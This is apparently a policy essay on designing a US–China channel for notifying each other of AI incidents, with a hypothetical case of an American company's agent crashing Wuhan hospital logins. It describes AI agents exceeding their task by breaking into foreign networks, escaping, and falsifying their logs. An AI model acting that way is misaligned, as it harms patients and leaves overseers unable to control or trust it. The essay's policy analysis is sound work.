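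Nobody has said who those staff will be. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing advanced models, but it has no power over the companies that make them. The National Security Agency has more influence, but it spies on China, which makes it an awkward partner. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds a similar one in Beijing, where the internet regulator, several ministries and the security services could each claim the role.

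American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the arrangement did not survive the change of American president. Asia Society mainly blames the arrangement's reliance on generalist diplomats and White House staff. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts.

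The channel also depends on companies, because the US government can share only the incidents it knows about. Triolo said both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had such rules for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Under the Chinese rules listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), providers must report illegal content or misuse "promptly". These rules may not cover an agent that breaks into a foreign hospital if no one misused the agent.

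### The IAPS proposals

Elmgren and Koh published their design for a channel after the May summit but before the two governments agreed on one. Their proposed channel would be voluntary, include only the United States and China, and cover shared dangers, including malfunctions, loss of control, stolen models and misuse by non-state groups. Gradual problems, such as a model slowly becoming less accurate, would not count as incidents.

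They suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical support from CAISI. The department already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction link with Russia. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Alternatively, the regulator could lead, so that messages reach technical experts sooner.

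They also propose three tiers that would govern when and how officials use the channel. They don't define the tiers in their preview of the design, but they borrow a distinction from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a NIST presentation on the forum's work, distinguishes between the continuous exchange of safety knowledge, formal notice of a particular incident, and the response to that incident. The tiers may follow the same lines, with routine exchanges at the bottom and joint work in an emergency at the top.

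The IAPS memo *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*, published after the September agreement, recommends a standard text template. With a template, officials would not have to compose a delicate letter in the middle of the night, and translation would be faster because both sides could agree on the meaning of each field in advance.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also written for IAPS, proposes standing talks based on the two militaries' regular meetings on maritime safety. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Participants would agree on definitions and notification procedures, routinely share information, and review incidents afterwards. Such talks would be too slow to stop a retaliatory strike, but officials may find an alarming message easier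 to believe if they have already met its sender.

Other proposals concern military systems. In 2021 the American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. Such an agreement suits drones and robotic ships because other forces can see them and they could follow agreed rules when they meet. A hacking agent is harder to include because it may go unnoticed until it has done damage.

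Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai went further in September 2026. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or other strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. His hotline could help if an American military AI agent acted in ways its operators didn't intend, since the civilian officials whom Elmgren and Koh would put in charge might know nothing about it.

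### How a channel can help without discussing attribution

Elmgren and Koh would not let officials use the channel to argue about attribution. The channel might still prevent misattribution, because a government can correct a mistake without accepting anybody else's conclusion about who was responsible. If Washington says that a company's AI agent was connected to a particular server at 9:04 on Monday morning and lists the commands it sent, Chinese investigators can draw the conclusion themselves.

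The rule also makes it easier to send a message early. Officials can report a time and an address within hours and add the rest later. If they also had to explain who was responsible, they would wait until they were sure, and their superiors would want to approve every word. Jiang's hotline would similarly let a government say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*.

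Early facts can change which explanations investigators consider. Chinese analysts who had been deciding whether American spies or a criminal gang was responsible would have a third possibility to check. Even a report that an AI agent had escaped and nobody yet knew where it was might persuade them to wait.

But Elmgren and Koh would also send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere, and a wrongly attributed accident would look like one of these to the accusing government. If Arvia had already decided that Belmark cut its power, it could have refused to use the channel when it needed it most. A safer rule would have technicians keep exchanging records whatever their leaders believe, and leave accusations to diplomats.

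Technical facts might prove that an American company's AI agent disabled a hospital without ruling out that an American official had asked for it.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital network

Suppose Larkwell, an invented American company, is testing an agent on a question about the cost of medical treatment. On Monday morning the agent gets into a server that handles logins for several hospitals in Wuhan. It tries an unfamiliar command, and the server fails. Doctors lose access to patients' records, the hospitals send ambulances elsewhere, and two patients die.

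The table traces a warning from Larkwell to Beijing. The times in the quick version are invented. In the slow version, the first three times come from the Medicare break-in, though the warning in that case went straight to the affected country. The fifth is the two days that China can take to answer a request on the existing defence link, and the others are guesses.

| Step | Quick | Slow | What could cause a delay |
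|---|---|---|---|
| Larkwell discovers what its agent did | 6 hours | 54 days | An alert shows strange traffic but not the damage |
| Larkwell tells the US government | 6 hours | 30 days | Its lawyers want a complete account first |
| The warning reaches somebody with authority | 1 hour | 9 days | It arrives in a mailbox for software flaws |
| Officials check it and agree on a message | 6 hours | 2 days | Agencies disagree about what to reveal |
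| A Chinese official acknowledges the message | 1 hour | 2 days | Nobody on duty has permission to reply |
| Technicians match it to the hospitals' records and brief the leaders | 4 hours | 2 days | The hospitals' records are with another ministry |
| **Total** | **24 hours** | **99 days** | |

Even in the quick version, half the time passes before the US government knows anything. A faster link between the capitals would save at most a few hours. Most of the possible improvement would come from Larkwell monitoring better and being more willing to report before it understands everything.

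A legal duty to report would help only if the deadline were short. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to a later edition of the Future of Life Institute's indicator (2025). If an American law gave Larkwell two days to report and it took both, the quick version would take 66 hours instead of 24, and Arvia's president ordered his strike on the third day.

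The European reports must also cover the harm, the chain of events and the root cause, which is too much for a first message to Beijing. Larkwell could begin with the server's address, the times, the commands, whether the agent had stopped, and when to expect an update. The commands would help the hospitals restore their systems, which gives Beijing a practical reason to read the message promptly even if it doubts the explanation.

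Beijing can raise the incident before Larkwell notices it. It knows about the failure within minutes, and could send Washington the server's address and the time it failed. American officials would pass these to AI companies, which could search one hour of records for that address. If Beijing asked after six hours, Washington took two to pass on the question and Larkwell took six to search, Larkwell would have the answer 14 hours after the failure, even if its own monitoring had caught nothing.

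This would save the most time when the company's monitoring is poor, so the channel should have a template for questions as well as notifications. But Beijing would have to ask the government it probably suspects.

### "A rogue AI did it"

An American spy agency that had disabled the hospitals on purpose could send the same message as Larkwell, because it would also know the exact times and commands. If these details matched the hospitals' records, Beijing would know that the sender had the attacker's records, but not whether the attack was an accident.

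Alpert wrote in *US v China* that the Australian break-in had raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI systems causing hostile actions without any political decision. Each genuine case makes it more believable when a government falsely blames an AI for an attack it ordered. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, supports a hotline but thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

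Records from before the attack would help. Larkwell could show the instructions for its test and evidence that the same agent had searched other websites for treatment costs that morning. A spy agency could invent all this in advance as a cover story, but it would have to do so for each operation, and records from any outside company whose servers the agent had used might contradict the story.

Larkwell could also make its logs harder to rewrite by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them every hour. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, so Beijing could later check the logs against it without having seen them at the time. A match would prove that nobody had changed the logs since the code was published, but they could still have been inaccurate when the agent's software wrote them, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs.

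Outside witnesses could support the company's account. IAPS has proposed contract terms for "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside AI companies and assess their safety practices. Beijing might not trust an American evaluator much more than it trusts Larkwell, but having several evaluators would make it harder to hide that an account was false.

The review of past incidents in Godek and Elmgren's plan comes closest to a joint investigation. It would probably come too late to prevent retaliation, but a government that expected a review would risk more by lying. A neutral laboratory could examine the logs sooner if the two countries had agreed on it beforehand. Washington would still be reluctant to show how an unreleased model works to anyone who might tell China. Pakistan asked twice for a joint investigation of India's stray missile and never got one.

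Repeated use would also weaken the excuse. Suppose that one in ten of the Chinese networks a stray agent might enter is valuable to American spies. A single accident in such a network would prove little. If three American accidents in a row happened there, the chance of that by luck alone would be 1 in 1,000. (Real accidents are not this random. An agent that a company is testing on hacking may well be drawn to the same targets as a spy.)

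Under the usual rules of state responsibility, a government that blames a private company's escaped agent may avoid liability altogether. It would have less reason to use this excuse if it still had to pay for the damage. The United States and China could agree to compensate victims of accidents caused by their companies without admitting state responsibility. This would need a separate agreement, because Elmgren and Koh's channel would carry information but create no enforceable commitments.

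A false excuse can also prevent a war. Beijing might disbelieve the story that Larkwell's agent had escaped but accept it in public because it didn't want to retaliate. The attacker would then go unpunished and might try again.

### Secrets and concessions

Useful messages reveal sensitive information. If Larkwell explains how its agent got into the hospitals, it may describe a flaw that American hospitals share, which Chinese hackers could exploit before anybody fixes it. American spies might be using the same flaw elsewhere and object to disclosing it. When Beijing asks a question, it has to name a server it knows is vulnerable. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

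Beijing needs the time, the address and the commands to match the attack to its own records, and it may be able to find the flaw from those records anyway. The fuller explanation could wait until both countries had repaired their systems. Larkwell would still reveal roughly what its agent can do, but the hospital failures would already have shown that.

China might also demand something in return for taking part. Elmgren and Koh say it has done this with earlier arrangements, and they think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI incidents about equally. There are signs that they do. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has repeatedly called for systems that warn of technological risks. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks, so that warnings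 don't depend on concessions over either.

The dispute over AI chips is an early test of the channel. Washington tightened its restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China still promised cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. This is mildly encouraging, but China gave up nothing by making the promise. It would be much better evidence if Beijing answered a message about AI in a week when it was refusing other calls.

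### Attackers neither government can speak for

If a criminal gang had disabled the hospitals with a stolen key to an American model, neither government could confess to the attack or promise that it would stop. Washington could still ask AI companies to search their records, and they might find the account the gang used. If they found nothing, Washington could tell Beijing which companies had looked and what they had searched for. That would be more convincing than a simple denial, but it wouldn't rule out an American attacker running an open-weight model on private machines.

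The two governments could also tell each other when both were victims. If hospitals in Ohio had failed the same morning, the American and Chinese technicians could compare the commands and look for a common source. Beijing would have to consider whether Washington had staged the failures in Ohio, but matching evidence from both countries would at least justify waiting.

A two-member channel also excludes other states. Elmgren and Koh prefer this for now because the United States and China lead in AI and fewer parties are easier to coordinate, though they would allow others to join later. If Larkwell were French, Beijing's question would lead Washington to search the wrong companies. Paris would need its own contact in Beijing or have to ask Washington to pass on a message from a company the Americans couldn't vouch for.
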